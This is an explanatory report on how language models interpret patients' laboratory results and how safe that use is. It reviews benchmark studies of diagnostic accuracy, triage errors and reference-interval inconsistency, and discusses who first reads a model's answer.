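# Safety assurance for language models that interpret laboratory test results

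## What does a language model do when it interprets a laboratory result?

Patients, clinicians and laboratories now use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to explain blood tests and other laboratory results. A large language model ("model" in this report) is a program trained on text that produces its answer one piece at a time, choosing each by probability. Its explanations are usually fluent whether or not they are right, and a wrong one can lead a person to ignore a dangerous result or worry about a harmless one. Safety assurance is evidence that a specific system, in a specific use, keeps the risk of such harm acceptably low.

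### What a laboratory report contains

Here is an invented report for a 58-year-old man who had routine blood tests.

| Analyte | Value | Unit | Reference interval | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 140 | mmol/L | 135–145 | |
| Potassium | 5.9 | mmol/L | 3.5–5.1 | High |
| Creatinine | 88 | µmol/L | 60–110 | |
| Haemoglobin | 126 | g/L | 130–170 | Low |

Comment: serum haemolysed, potassium may be falsely high, please repeat.

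An analyte is the substance or quantity that a test measures. Its value has no meaning without the unit, because laboratories use different units. An American laboratory, for example, would print this man's creatinine as 1.0 mg/dL. The reference interval is the range that holds the central 95% of results from a defined healthy group tested by a given method. The laboratory's computer prints a flag when a value falls outside that range. The comment is free text, and here the laboratory uses it to warn that red blood cells burst in the sample, usually because of how someone drew or handled it. The burst cells released potassium into the fluid that the analyser measured, so the potassium in the man's body may be normal.

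Reference intervals are set to exclude one healthy person in twenty, so a flag is not a diagnosis. Doctors also use decision limits, values at which guidelines call for a diagnosis or action, regardless of the spread in healthy people. For haemoglobin, the reference interval here starts at 130 g/L, while hospitals commonly consider a transfusion for a stable patient at around 70 g/L. The man's 126 is just below the reference interval but far above the transfusion limit. A critical value is a result so abnormal that the laboratory must tell a clinician at once. Suppose this laboratory telephones a clinician about any potassium result of 6.2 mmol/L or more. It would flag the man's 5.9 but would not telephone about it.

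A sensible reading of the whole report would be that the haemoglobin is slightly low and needs following up, the sodium and creatinine are unremarkable, and the potassium is unknown until the repeat test comes back. It would also take into account facts missing from the report, especially his earlier results and his medicines. Some blood pressure drugs raise potassium, so the repeat is more urgent if he takes one.

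### How a model produces its answer

If the man pastes his report into a chatbot and asks what it means, the software cuts the text into tokens (short pieces of words and numbers). The model calculates a probability for each token that could come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The software usually picks partly at random, so the same question can produce "slightly high" one time and "dangerously high" another, and the rest of the answer builds on those words.

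Chance is only one source of variation. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026), a review of artificial intelligence in clinical chemistry, also lists the wording of the question, the amount of context in it, and the provider's updates to the model. In the invented case, if the man types in his four numbers but leaves out the comment, the model has no information about the haemolysis and may treat 5.9 as his true potassium. The review contrasts language models with older machine learning in laboratories, which takes structured numbers or images and returns a predefined kind of output, such as a category or a probability. It advises laboratories to fix and document the prompt, the settings and the model version, and to reassess performance after any substantive update, but a patient at home can't do any of this.

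### Patients who ask a chatbot

How much harm a wrong answer can do depends on who reads it first. When a patient asks a chatbot, the patient is often the only person who could notice a mistake, and probably asked because they didn't understand the result. Justin Honce, a neuroradiologist at UCHealth in Colorado, says in KFF Health News' *An AI Assistant Can Interpret Those Lab Results for You* that people without medical training can find it very difficult to know whether a chatbot has made a mistake.

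American patients often receive a result before anyone has explained it. The federal 21st Century Cures Act prohibits "information blocking", meaning needless interference with access to electronic health information. Under the government's guidance, *Are actors (for example, health care providers) expected to release test results* (2021), providers don't have to release results unprompted, but they must respond promptly when a patient requests them, and an unnecessary delay may count as information blocking. Many accounts describe the law more broadly, as an order to release every result at once.

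In practice, the rule has led to nearly immediate release of results. *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* (Richwine, 2026) reports that the US health department indicated that blanket delay policies would probably breach the rule, even where the clinician had not yet seen the result, and that many organisations changed their policies accordingly. Patients can ask for a delay, and a provider who agrees is unlikely to be blocking information, according to the guidance *Can an actor grant a patient's request to delay the release* (2022). But only 28% of the patients in Richwine's data said that anyone had offered them a choice about seeing results before a clinician could discuss them.

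Bather, Pagán, Lindenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Viewing and Comprehension of Immediately Released Test Results*, analysed a national survey from 2024. Of the 4,982 respondents who had had a medical test in the past year and whose provider had offered them online access to their records, 68.6% had looked at results before hearing from a clinician. Within that group, 34.9% said they understood very well what the results showed and meant for their care, 31.7% said well, 26.8% fairly well and 6.6% poorly.

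Richwine used the same survey, so the similar finding that 66% of patients understood their results well or very well is not independent confirmation. The share who looked at their results first is lower, at 58%, because the sample also includes patients who never opened a portal. Compared with the 66% who understood their results, 89% of patients said that clinicians usually or always explain things clearly during visits. Understanding also varied with digital literacy, from 53% in the lowest quarter to 77% in the highest.

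These are all self-ratings, and neither study checked whether people who felt they understood a result had understood it correctly. The survey also covered medical tests in general, including scans. About a third of early viewers therefore had an obvious reason to look for help, but it is unknown how many of the confident two-thirds were mistaken.

José Pagán, one of the study's authors, suggested in Rutgers' *Most patients view their test results before their doctor* (2026) that health systems use AI to summarise results in plain language and make follow-up questions easy. By then several companies were offering this directly to the public. In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a waiting list for a service that connects to medical records and explains recent test results, but is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in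 ChatGPT* (2026) announced the rollout to adults across the United States, on free and paid plans. With the user's permission, the model can now draw on connected laboratory results in any conversation and compare a new result with older ones. OpenAI dropped the requirement to use a separate health area because more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside it. The company says more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, and it acknowledges that the product "can still make mistakes".

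Anthropic launched similar connections alongside Claude for Healthcare, its tools for hospitals and insurers. American subscribers to its Pro and Max plans can link their laboratory results and health records to Claude, which will explain the results in plain language and prepare questions for an appointment. Quest Diagnostics (2026), a testing company that serves about one in three American adults each year, added a chat feature to its patient portal in March. The feature runs on Google's Gemini and reads up to five years of a person's Quest results. Epic, whose records software many American hospitals use, has an assistant called Emmie that can refer to laboratory results in the patient's chart.

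A direct connection removes one kind of mistake, since nobody has to retype a number or remember to copy the comment. The patient is still the first reader. Under Quest's terms, users should not start, stop or change treatment based on the answers unless their provider advises it, so the checking is left to a clinician who may never see the conversation.

Many people paste their results into a chatbot instead of using a connected product. In a poll from February and March 2026, KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that 13% of American adults had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, to an AI tool to get an explanation or advice. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, a quarter said they use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and similar shares said they use them to understand a doctor's diagnosis or laboratory results.

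Judith Miller, a 76-year-old in Milwaukee, told KFF Health News that her doctor had messaged that her blood tests were fine overall, but the report listed a raised carbon dioxide and a low anion gap (a figure calculated from the salts in the blood). While she waited for a reply to her question, she put the results into Claude, which reported nothing alarming, and she stopped worrying. Four weeks and several messages later, the doctor repeated the tests and added one that Miller had suggested, and the results were normal. In an older trade article, G2 Intelligence's *LLMs and the Lab*, the patient advocate Michele Mitchell said that the results of an unusual test on her husband came back a couple of weeks before his next appointment. She put them into ChatGPT, and its explanations made her much more comfortable about the wait. The reassurance seems to have been justified in Miller's case,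 but false reassurance would have felt the same to both women, and no one with medical training was reading the answers while they waited.

### Clinicians who edit a draft

In hospitals, the model more often writes for a clinician. Memorial Hermann, a health system in Houston, uses an Epic tool called Art. When a clinician opens a new laboratory or imaging result, Art drafts a note to the patient in everyday language, which the clinician can edit before sending. Stanford Health Care has built its own drafting assistant. If such a draft contains a mistake, its first reader is a trained clinician who has the patient's chart open, knows what medicines the patient takes and can see the haemolysis comment.

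Health systems already do this on a large scale. Memorial Hermann (2026) reports that Art has helped its staff write over 55,000 messages. Yu had earlier reported in *Are Large Language Models ready for the lab medicine?* that more than 180 health systems were using Epic's drafting tool for over a million messages a month, though that total covers patient messages in general.

It is harder to tell whether clinicians use their chance to catch mistakes. Memorial Hermann reports that when clinicians started from a draft, they saved an average of nine seconds per comment and patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages. Neither number measures whether the comments were correct. Clinicians may choose the draft for simpler results, which would raise fewer questions anyway, and a patient who is wrongly told that all is well might also not reply.

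### Laboratories that add comments or check reports

Laboratories can also use a model to draft the interpretive comment on a report or pick out reports that need a specialist's attention. A laboratory scientist or pathologist then reads its output first. They are best placed to notice a mistake about the sample, because they can check the analyser's haemolysis reading or the tube itself.

Laboratories have moved more slowly than consumer companies. At a June round table of American laboratory leaders published by CAP TODAY (2026), Gaurav Sharma of Henry Ford Health spoke only of "early discussions" about using AI to summarise reports and add comments. Diana Kremitske of Geisinger advised caution and raised the question of liability if a tool interprets results without physician oversight. Walter Henricks said the Cleveland Clinic's portal links patients to general reference material but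 offers no commentary on the individual result. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad found that many applications in the wider research on laboratory AI also have limited support, relying on retrospective data or on validation within a single institution.

One of the more developed examples is in flow cytometry, which identifies and counts types of blood cell. In *Enhancing Clinical Workflow Efficiency in Flow Cytometry Reporting with LLMs*, researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model to draft the interpretive part of the report. The model commented on abnormal cell counts about as well as expert pathologists did, and in a simulation it shortened the time one pathologist needed to finalise reports. But the rarer an abnormality was, the less often the model commented on it. The researchers therefore recommend using it to write first drafts, with an expert signing off each report.

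That sign-off matters even more when results are released immediately. If a laboratory let a model add comments that no one read, they would go straight to the portal, and the patient would again be the first reader, this time of comments under the laboratory's name.

### Why a high average score is not safety assurance

Suppose two models each explain 1,000 reports and get 980 right, so both score 98%. The first model's twenty mistakes are clumsy descriptions of a normal sodium. With the second, twenty patients with a potassium above the critical value read that they can wait for their next appointment, and some of them could die. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad call for a similar distinction between errors in studies of software that verifies results. Researchers should report the rate of unnecessary holds separately from the rate of wrongly released results, because a hold wastes time and labour,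 while a wrongly released result can reach the clinician.

A safety claim has to include how the model will be used, because the risk to patients depends on how many mistakes readers catch as well as on the model's score. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 answers. If clinicians catch four out of five of those mistakes, one patient in 5,000 receives one. If patients read the answers alone and catch none, one in 1,000 does.

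The system also needs a precise name, and a product name may not be enough. When Health in ChatGPT launched in July, free users got GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so evidence about one model did not automatically cover everyone using the product. OpenAI reported that every GPT-5.6 model outperformed GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, an evaluation built from challenging health tasks, and that physicians tested the product extensively before release. This is decent evidence that the newer models are better, but the announcement does not report how often a user with a dangerous laboratory result comes away believing that it can wait, which is the figure an assurance argument would need.

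## How well do current models interpret laboratory reports?

Published research doesn't provide that figure either, but it comes closer. Some researchers have counted the mistakes models make on textbook cases, real blood counts and examination questions. Others have tested whether chatbots send people to hospital when they should. The best models now get most clear, complete cases right, but they do worse when given less clinical background. None of the laboratory studies covers a model released since mid-2026.

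### Textbook cases

In the newest head-to-head comparison, from September, Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026, *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*) gave ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 the same 100 cases from a textbook for medical students and junior doctors. Each case has a short history, examination findings and the first test results, followed by about three open questions, such as what the diagnosis is and what to do next. A researcher typed or pasted every case into the public version of each chatbot.

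Two specialists scored each answer without knowing which model had written it, giving up to six points each for diagnosis, interpretation, management and safety. They also flagged answers with any recommendation that was clearly unsafe or clearly against guidelines. The models then answered 500 multiple-choice questions about the same cases.

| | ChatGPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
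| Mean score (out of 24) | 22.5 | 21.1 | 20.6 |
| Diagnosis fully right | 88% | 84% | 82% |
| Clearly unsafe or guideline-discordant advice | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| Multiple-choice questions right | 96% | 95% | 94% |

These are good results. All three models scored slightly above their own averages on the 32 cases from chemical pathology, immunology and genetics, the section closest to an ordinary blood test report. All three scored lowest on management, the part of an answer a patient would act on. The safety figures are based on two, four and five answers, too few to rank the models.

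The safety flag also catches only blatant mistakes. Ulutaş and Pekmezci warn that an answer without a flag may still leave something out, recommend too many tests or delay urgent care. The true rate of unsafe advice is therefore probably higher than 2% to 5%.

Another reason to expect worse results in practice is that the textbook was already in print, so the models may have seen the cases and their answers in training. The researchers wrote the multiple-choice questions themselves, so a model could not repeat a published answer key, but it could still recognise the case. Mixing old and new material gives a cleaner check. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) used 50 published questions and 50 written for the study.

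Each model also answered each case only once, so the benchmark cannot show whether a second attempt would have produced a different diagnosis. The models received only text, but in practice a specialist may need to look at a blood smear, an analyser's warning or a series of earlier results. Textbook cases contain facts selected for their relevance, whereas a real patient's results may be incomplete or contradict one another.

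### Real blood counts

*Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* (Ye, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead used real reports of complete blood counts, which measure red cells, white cells and platelets, from 100 patients on their first visit to a hospital in Hangzhou, China. All had blood diseases, ranging from iron deficiency to acute leukaemia. The prompt included the patient's age, sex, complaint and examination findings, the doctor's initial suspicion, and the full report with its reference intervals and the analyser's alerts.

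Each model had to explain the alerts, list the abnormal results, relate them to one another, suggest up to three diagnoses and advise on what to do. Four laboratory physicians marked the answers without knowing which model had written them. They distinguished hallucinations (invented facts) from reasoning errors (conclusions without enough clinical support). The researchers then removed only what the doctor suspected from the prompt and asked for the diagnosis again.

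| Number out of 100 patients, or number of errors | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right, with the doctor's suspicion | 93 | 92 | 89 |
| First diagnosis right, without it | 79 | 77 | 72 |
| First diagnosis matched the doctor's suspicion | 91 | 80 | 96 |
| Hallucinations | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Reasoning errors in advice on what to do | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The best model depends on the measure. GPT-5 named the right disease most often, but the physicians gave DeepSeek R1 higher marks for accuracy, clarity and three other qualities. The two models had similar safety scores.

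The models also made different kinds of errors. All twelve of GPT-5's hallucinations concerned the analyser's alerts. Some were instructions to correct the white cell count by hand, which modern analysers do automatically. Following these instructions would waste time and delay the report, but a laboratory scientist would probably spot the error. DeepSeek R1's one hallucination was a misread threshold in a reference interval, which could make a normal result look abnormal or an abnormal one look normal. Grok 4 did not hallucinate, but nine times it gave generic advice that did not fit the patient's blood count. All three models sometimes inferred from a single result, without using the patient's history, that a disease was present or getting worse, and this mistake carried over into the suggested diagnosis.

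The drop of 14 to 17 points without the doctor's suspicion matters most for patients. Much of the models' apparent skill came from that hint. Grok 4 matched the doctor's suspicion in 96 cases but the final diagnosis in 89, and Ye and colleagues conclude that it tended to confirm what the prompt suggested. DeepSeek R1 followed the doctor's suspicion less closely, matching it in 80 cases and the final diagnosis in 92, so in at least 12 cases it named the right disease when the doctor had suspected something else. Yet its score fell almost as far as Grok 4's without the hint.

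A patient who pastes a blood count into a chatbot usually can't give such a hint, so 72% to 79% is a better guide to that use than 89% to 93%. Even the lower figures may overstate how well the models would do, because the models still had the complaint and the examination findings, and Ye and colleagues had excluded patients whose blood counts were normal or offered only subtle clues. Everyone in the sample was ill, so the study can't show how often a model would find disease in a healthy person. However, the prompt may have lowered the scores, since it limited answers to 500 words, banned disclaimers and was in Chinese. The researchers ran the test in August 2025, and all three companies have released newer models since.

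D'Urso, Paladini and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Interpretation of Clinical Chemistry*, gave 100 real reports from three Italian laboratories to a chatbot built on Claude. Unlike some other tests on real reports, theirs found no errors, according to their three reviewers. The task was easier because the chatbot only had to explain the results, not make a diagnosis. The researchers had also chosen Claude after comparing several models, partly because it did best in preliminary tests with laboratory data.

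A count of zero errors also depends on what reviewers consider an error. In one answer, the chatbot described a 35-year-old woman's homocysteine (an amino acid that builds up when folate is low) as "critically elevated" and said that it and her vitamin deficiencies needed immediate medical attention. Many doctors would consider that answer a false alarm and book her a routine appointment.

### Scores that newer models have overtaken

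Examination scores have risen so fast that figures from early 2025 are already out of date. In *Evaluation of the Performance of Advanced Large Language Models in Laboratory Medicine*, Jung, Kim and colleagues tested 12 models on 320 multiple-choice questions from Korean residency examinations for doctors training as laboratory specialists. The top scorers from each company were Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro (80.0%), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (77.2%) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (74.1%). These three averaged about 84% in haematology and in clinical chemistry, 83% in immunology, 81% in genetics and 75% in microbiology, but only 50% in transfusion medicine. All three beat the average trainee in every subject except transfusion medicine, where only Gemini 2.0 Pro did.

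*Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* (2026) reported scores of 96.1% to 97.9% for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on genetics questions from a Turkish specialty examination. The examinations differ, so the gap from 81% isn't an exact measure of progress. But the models in Ulutaş and Pekmezci's benchmark also scored 94% or more on multiple-choice questions, so 80% is not the current ceiling. Neither newer study reports transfusion medicine separately, so it is unclear whether models are still weak in that area. Many of the Korean transfusion questions depended on local rules, which a model trained mostly on other countries' texts may not have learned.

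The types of error found in the Korean study may stay relevant longer than the scores. Four clinical pathologists read the explanations given by Gemini 2.0 Pro, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and sorted the wrong answers by cause. They attributed between 51% and 57% of each model's errors to faulty reasoning, and most of the rest to misread images or unfamiliarity with Korean practice. In clinical chemistry, the subject with the most numbers to interpret, faulty reasoning accounted for at least 71% of each model's errors. Better reference material would probably not have prevented most of those reasoning errors. The models also gave correct answers without a sound explanation on between 1% and 3% of all questions.

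Jung and colleagues asked every question three times, with the models set to choose the most probable token at each step. Each model gave the same answer all three times for between 93% and 100% of the questions. That is reassuring for a laboratory that controls its settings, but patients usually can't turn off the randomness in a chatbot, and a written explanation can vary more than a choice among five options. Consistent answers can also be wrong. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the same answer three times to all 320 questions and got only 52.8% of them right.

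An older study of patients' own questions now has mainly historical value. In 2024, He, Bhasuran and colleagues, in *Quality of Answers of Generative Large Language Models Versus Peer Users*, compared replies from GPT-4, four weaker models and users of the website Yahoo! Answers to 53 questions about laboratory results posted on that site. GPT-4 did best, but the comparison favored it because GPT-4 itself judged the replies to most of the questions, and the human replies were often a single sentence telling the person to see a doctor.

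Medical experts rated the answers to only seven questions. They gave GPT-4's accuracy one of the top two marks in 32 of 35 ratings. He et al. still noticed an answer that predicted diabetes from a high glucose result even though the patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over roughly three months, was normal. Another answer described a critically low iron result only as abnormal.

The best-known rates of unsafe advice to patients are old. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 questions to four chatbots in late 2024. Physicians judged 5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers unsafe, compared with about 13% each for GPT-4o and Llama. The questions covered general primary care, not laboratory results, and only one physician judged each answer.

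Some of the mistakes would still be dangerous for someone with an abnormal blood test. For example, Gemini advised eating more potassium-rich food to lower blood pressure, but this can raise potassium to a dangerous level in people who have kidney disease or take certain medicines. The physicians complained most often that the chatbots answered without first asking about the patient. All four companies have since replaced these models, so the percentages should not be taken as estimates of current risk.

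### False alarms and false reassurance

Of the two mistakes that He and colleagues noticed, the false alarm about diabetes could lead to worry and another blood test, while the false reassurance about a critical result could delay treatment that the patient needs that day. Studies of triage (sorting patients by urgency) call the first kind of mistake over-triage and the second under-triage.

Early evidence suggested that chatbots raise false alarms when answering laboratory questions. *The application and challenges of ChatGPT in laboratory medicine* (Niu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) reviews a comparison in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Le Chat answered questions from an online health forum. The chatbots overestimated how serious the situation was in 22% to 33% of cases, while physicians did so in 1%.

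The most widely discussed test of 2026 found large errors towards both too much and too little urgency. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios in January, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added objective findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race, sex and circumstances. ChatGPT Health had to choose whether the patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

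Among cases with one clearly correct triage level, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 emergency variants (51.6%), recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged 83 of 128 variants that people could safely have managed at home (64.8%), mostly by recommending a routine appointment. The emergency figure comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). In a separate set of textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, it recommended the emergency department every time.

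Adding objective findings reduced over-triage of harmless cases from 95.3% to 34.4%. Under-triage of emergencies rose from 46.9% to 56.2%, but that difference could easily be chance. The separate counts for ketoacidosis are more worrying, because they imply that ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 16 variants without laboratory results but in only 11 of 16 with them. The results did show ketoacidosis, yet one answer described the potassium and creatinine as "currently okay, which is reassuring".

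Something similar happened with a patient who had thought about taking an overdose. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 with normal blood tests, even though normal blood tests don't indicate a lower risk of suicide. These are small numbers from single scenarios, but they suggest that normal results can make an answer falsely reassuring about a danger the tests don't measure.

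ChatGPT Health ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini, at the time, and at least part of this result does not hold for stronger models. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the original cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the ketoacidosis case that included laboratory results, all six recommended the emergency department in every run, whatever the question format. The researchers used the models directly, not through ChatGPT Health, and tested one variant of each case instead of 16.

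Their results for the four emergency cases as a group depended heavily on how the models had to answer:

| Format | Under-triage of emergencies |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter from A to D | 17% |
| Same facts in a patient's words, answer as a letter | 21% |
| Original wording without the answer instructions, free text | 35% |
| Same facts in a patient's words, free text | 50% |

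In free text, the models tended to give conditional advice. For the ketoacidosis patient without laboratory results, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, converted every answer into a letter based only on its main recommendation, and the letter was often the one for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. None of the misses was less urgent than that. A clinician reviewed a sample of 23 answers, many of them chosen because they were hard to score, and rated 20 as safe.

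Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that much of the headline failure rate comes from how researchers measure it, but they acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its score. The 50% probably overstates the danger, because many of those patients would have read that they needed care the same day. The 17% from the lettered format isn't a patient's real risk either, because patients read prose, and conditional advice protects them only if they carry out the check and act on it.

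The same experiment is the best available evidence on whether current models tend to over-triage or under-triage when they have measurements. In free text, cases with laboratory results or other objective data produced 76 over-triage judgements and 34 under-triage judgements. Cases with only symptoms produced 94 over-triage judgements and 103 under-triage judgements. Measurements therefore improved accuracy overall, and most of the remaining errors were false alarms.

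*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 study, includes the newest models in any of these tests. One of them, ChatGPT-5.5, is from the same generation as the model that free users of Health in ChatGPT received in July. The study tested the models on questions from people with breathing problems, not on laboratory reports.

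| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-triage, all answers | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Under-triage, all answers | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triage, high-risk questions | 8% | 16% | 22% |

These rates are far below those for ChatGPT Health in January, though the questions were different. Every model under-triaged the high-risk questions more often than the full set, so the average understates the risk to the people who most need the right answer.

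Because the two kinds of error differ in harm, developers can set a separate limit for each before a test. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (August 2026) set limits of 5% for under-triage of urgent cases and 30% for over-triage. The assistant under-triaged 6.9% of urgent cases and over-triaged 11.0% of less urgent ones, so it met only the over-triage limit.

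Patients can't use a chatbot's stated confidence to tell which answers to doubt. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers asked each chatbot for a recommendation and a confidence rating. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of all ratings, including those for all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

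## Why do reference intervals cause mistakes?

To call a result high or low, a model usually compares it with a reference interval. Each interval applies to a particular group of people and test method, and even then one healthy person in twenty falls outside it. A model can therefore mislead a patient by using the wrong interval, or by using the right one and overinterpreting the result.

### How laboratories set an interval

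The standard way to set a reference interval is to measure the analyte in at least 120 healthy people, sort the results, and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. With 120 people, each limit falls at about the third result from the end, so a few unusual volunteers can shift it. Doing this for every test is a lot of work, so many laboratories instead adopt the analyser manufacturer's interval and check it on about 20 local people.

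Intervals differ between laboratories partly because their methods differ. Manufacturers calibrate sodium and potassium tests against shared reference materials, so two analysers give nearly the same result for the same sample. Results for many hormones and tumour markers differ more between analysers, so a patient who changes laboratories can go from "normal" to "high" without any change in their body. Results also depend on the type of sample. Potassium is slightly higher in serum than in plasma because clotting releases some from platelets.

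The patient's age, sex and circumstances also change what is normal. The man in the invented report had a haemoglobin of 126 g/L, which is low for a man, but intervals for women commonly start at about 120. His creatinine of 88 µmol/L was unremarkable, but in a pregnant woman it would be a reason to check her kidneys, because pregnancy normally lowers creatinine. Teenagers have more alkaline phosphatase in their blood than adults because growing bone releases it.

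In *Lab-AI*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) looked at 122 lab tests listed on MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's website for patients. For 40 of them, the normal range depended on the patient or on how the sample was taken. Sex mattered for 22 tests, age for 16 and pregnancy for three. But Wang and colleagues say most patient portals show everyone the same range.

### Twenty tests on a healthy person

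Even a perfectly chosen interval produces flags in healthy people. If a healthy person has one test, the chance that the result falls inside its interval is 0.95. If the person has 20 tests and the results are independent of one another, the chance that all 20 fall inside is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one result outside its interval is therefore:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

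The true figure is somewhat lower because real results are not fully independent. Haemoglobin and haematocrit, for example, usually rise and fall together. But someone who has a large panel of tests should still expect a flag or two, and a model that explains each flag as a possible sign of disease will alarm many healthy people.

How far a result lies outside the reference interval matters more than whether it is flagged. *LLMonFHIR* describes an app that lets patients ask a model about their health records. Physicians who reviewed the app found that it mostly judged correctly whether results were in range, but sometimes described values as excessively high when they were only marginally outside the range.

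### What ChatGPT answered when asked for an interval

*ChatGPT and reference intervals* (Meyer, Schömig and Streichert, 2025), from University Hospital Cologne, is the largest study of models and reference intervals. It tested whether a model that has to supply an interval itself gives the same one each time. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o for the lower limit, upper limit and unit of many analytes. The patient was always 30 years old, 170 cm tall and 70 kg, and either male or female. For each analyte and sex, the researchers sent the same prompt 100 times per session, in two sessions a day for five days, for a total of 726,000 requests.

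Meyer and colleagues analysed only 246,842 of the answers, covering 47 analytes. They excluded most of the others because of inconsistent units, dropping any analyte for which fewer than 80% of the repeated answers used the same unit notation. This removed 75 analytes and 410,645 requests. Some of the inconsistency was harmless, such as "liter" in one answer and "litre" in another. But the researchers suspect that the models are least reliable on the analytes with the most erratic units, so the published figures may be too favourable.

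They measured consistency with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a set of answers as a percentage of their mean. The median coefficient was 26.5% for lower limits and 15.8% for upper limits. Suppose a model's answers for an upper limit follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 units and a coefficient of variation of 15.8%. The model would then classify a patient's result of 105 as normal in roughly four conversations out of ten and high in the rest.

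The medians don't show the large differences between analytes. The coefficient of variation was above 129% for a quarter of the lower limits, partly because many tumour markers have a lower limit at or near zero, and dividing by a tiny mean makes even a trivial difference look huge. The upper limits are the better guide, and the middle half of their coefficients of variation ranged from 4.5% to 45.3%.

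Analytes without standardisation had coefficients of variation three times as high as well-standardised ones for the lower limit, and more than twice as high for the upper limit. Blood pH was among the least variable analytes, and the tumour markers CA 19-9 and free PSA were among the most variable. Meyer and colleagues think the models had fewer good training texts for such tests. The texts they did have would also have disagreed with one another, because laboratories use different intervals for them.

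The study measured consistency but not accuracy. The researchers also didn't ask the models to interpret a result, so the study can't show how many patients would have received wrong advice.

These are also old models, released in 2023 and 2024, and consistency was already improving quickly among them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's median coefficient of variation for upper limits was nearly four times GPT-4o's. Nobody seems to have published a repeat on newer models, so the Cologne percentages can't be used to estimate how current chatbots behave.

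The closest recent evidence comes from *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), which tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as when a vaccine is due and which prescriptions the government subsidises. Like a reference interval, such a rule depends on the place and the patient group, and a model can't work it out from general medical knowledge. Without the text of the rule, the models answered between 51.5% and 92.7% of the questions correctly. These scores show that many current models still get local details wrong, but not whether a model would give the same answer twice. One general practitioner wrote all the answer keys, and no one has independently reviewed them yet.

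### Using the wrong range

A model can end up with the wrong range in several ways, and they don't all affect the same tests.

If the patient's message contains no interval, the model has to supply one. The choice hardly matters for potassium, because laboratories' intervals differ by only a few tenths of a unit, but for a tumour marker it can affect whether the patient reads "normal" or "raised". The most alarming example from Cologne concerned ciclosporin, a drug that prevents transplant rejection. The model took a usual target of 50 to 200 ng/mL, needlessly multiplied both ends by the patient's weight, and gave a range of 3,500 to 14,000, so a patient with a toxic level of 1,000 would have seemed badly underdosed.

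Newer models also give instructions when they shouldn't. Epstein included five vaccination questions for which the Australian guideline deliberately gives no instruction, but 82% of the models' answers gave one.

Researchers can also introduce unsuitable ranges. *Prompting Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Clinical Prediction* (2024) used GPT-4 to supply units and reference ranges for two hospital datasets. GPT-4 did so for more than 80% of the measurements, though some of its units did not match the data. Where the medical literature had no range, the researchers used the middle half of the values in their own dataset. Such a range automatically labels half of those values abnormal, but in a prompt it looks exactly like a reference interval.

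Sometimes the interval is real but belongs to another group. Wang and colleagues asked older models which facts about a patient change the normal range for each test. GPT-4 listed none for hCG, the hormone that pregnancy tests detect. GPT-4 Turbo left out pregnancy for progesterone, which rises steeply in pregnant women. Epstein found a milder version of the problem in the newer models. They did no worse overall on 20 questions about the health of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, for whom Australia has many separate rules. But on a few of these questions, the wrong answers gave the rule for the general population, an outdated rule or another country's rule.

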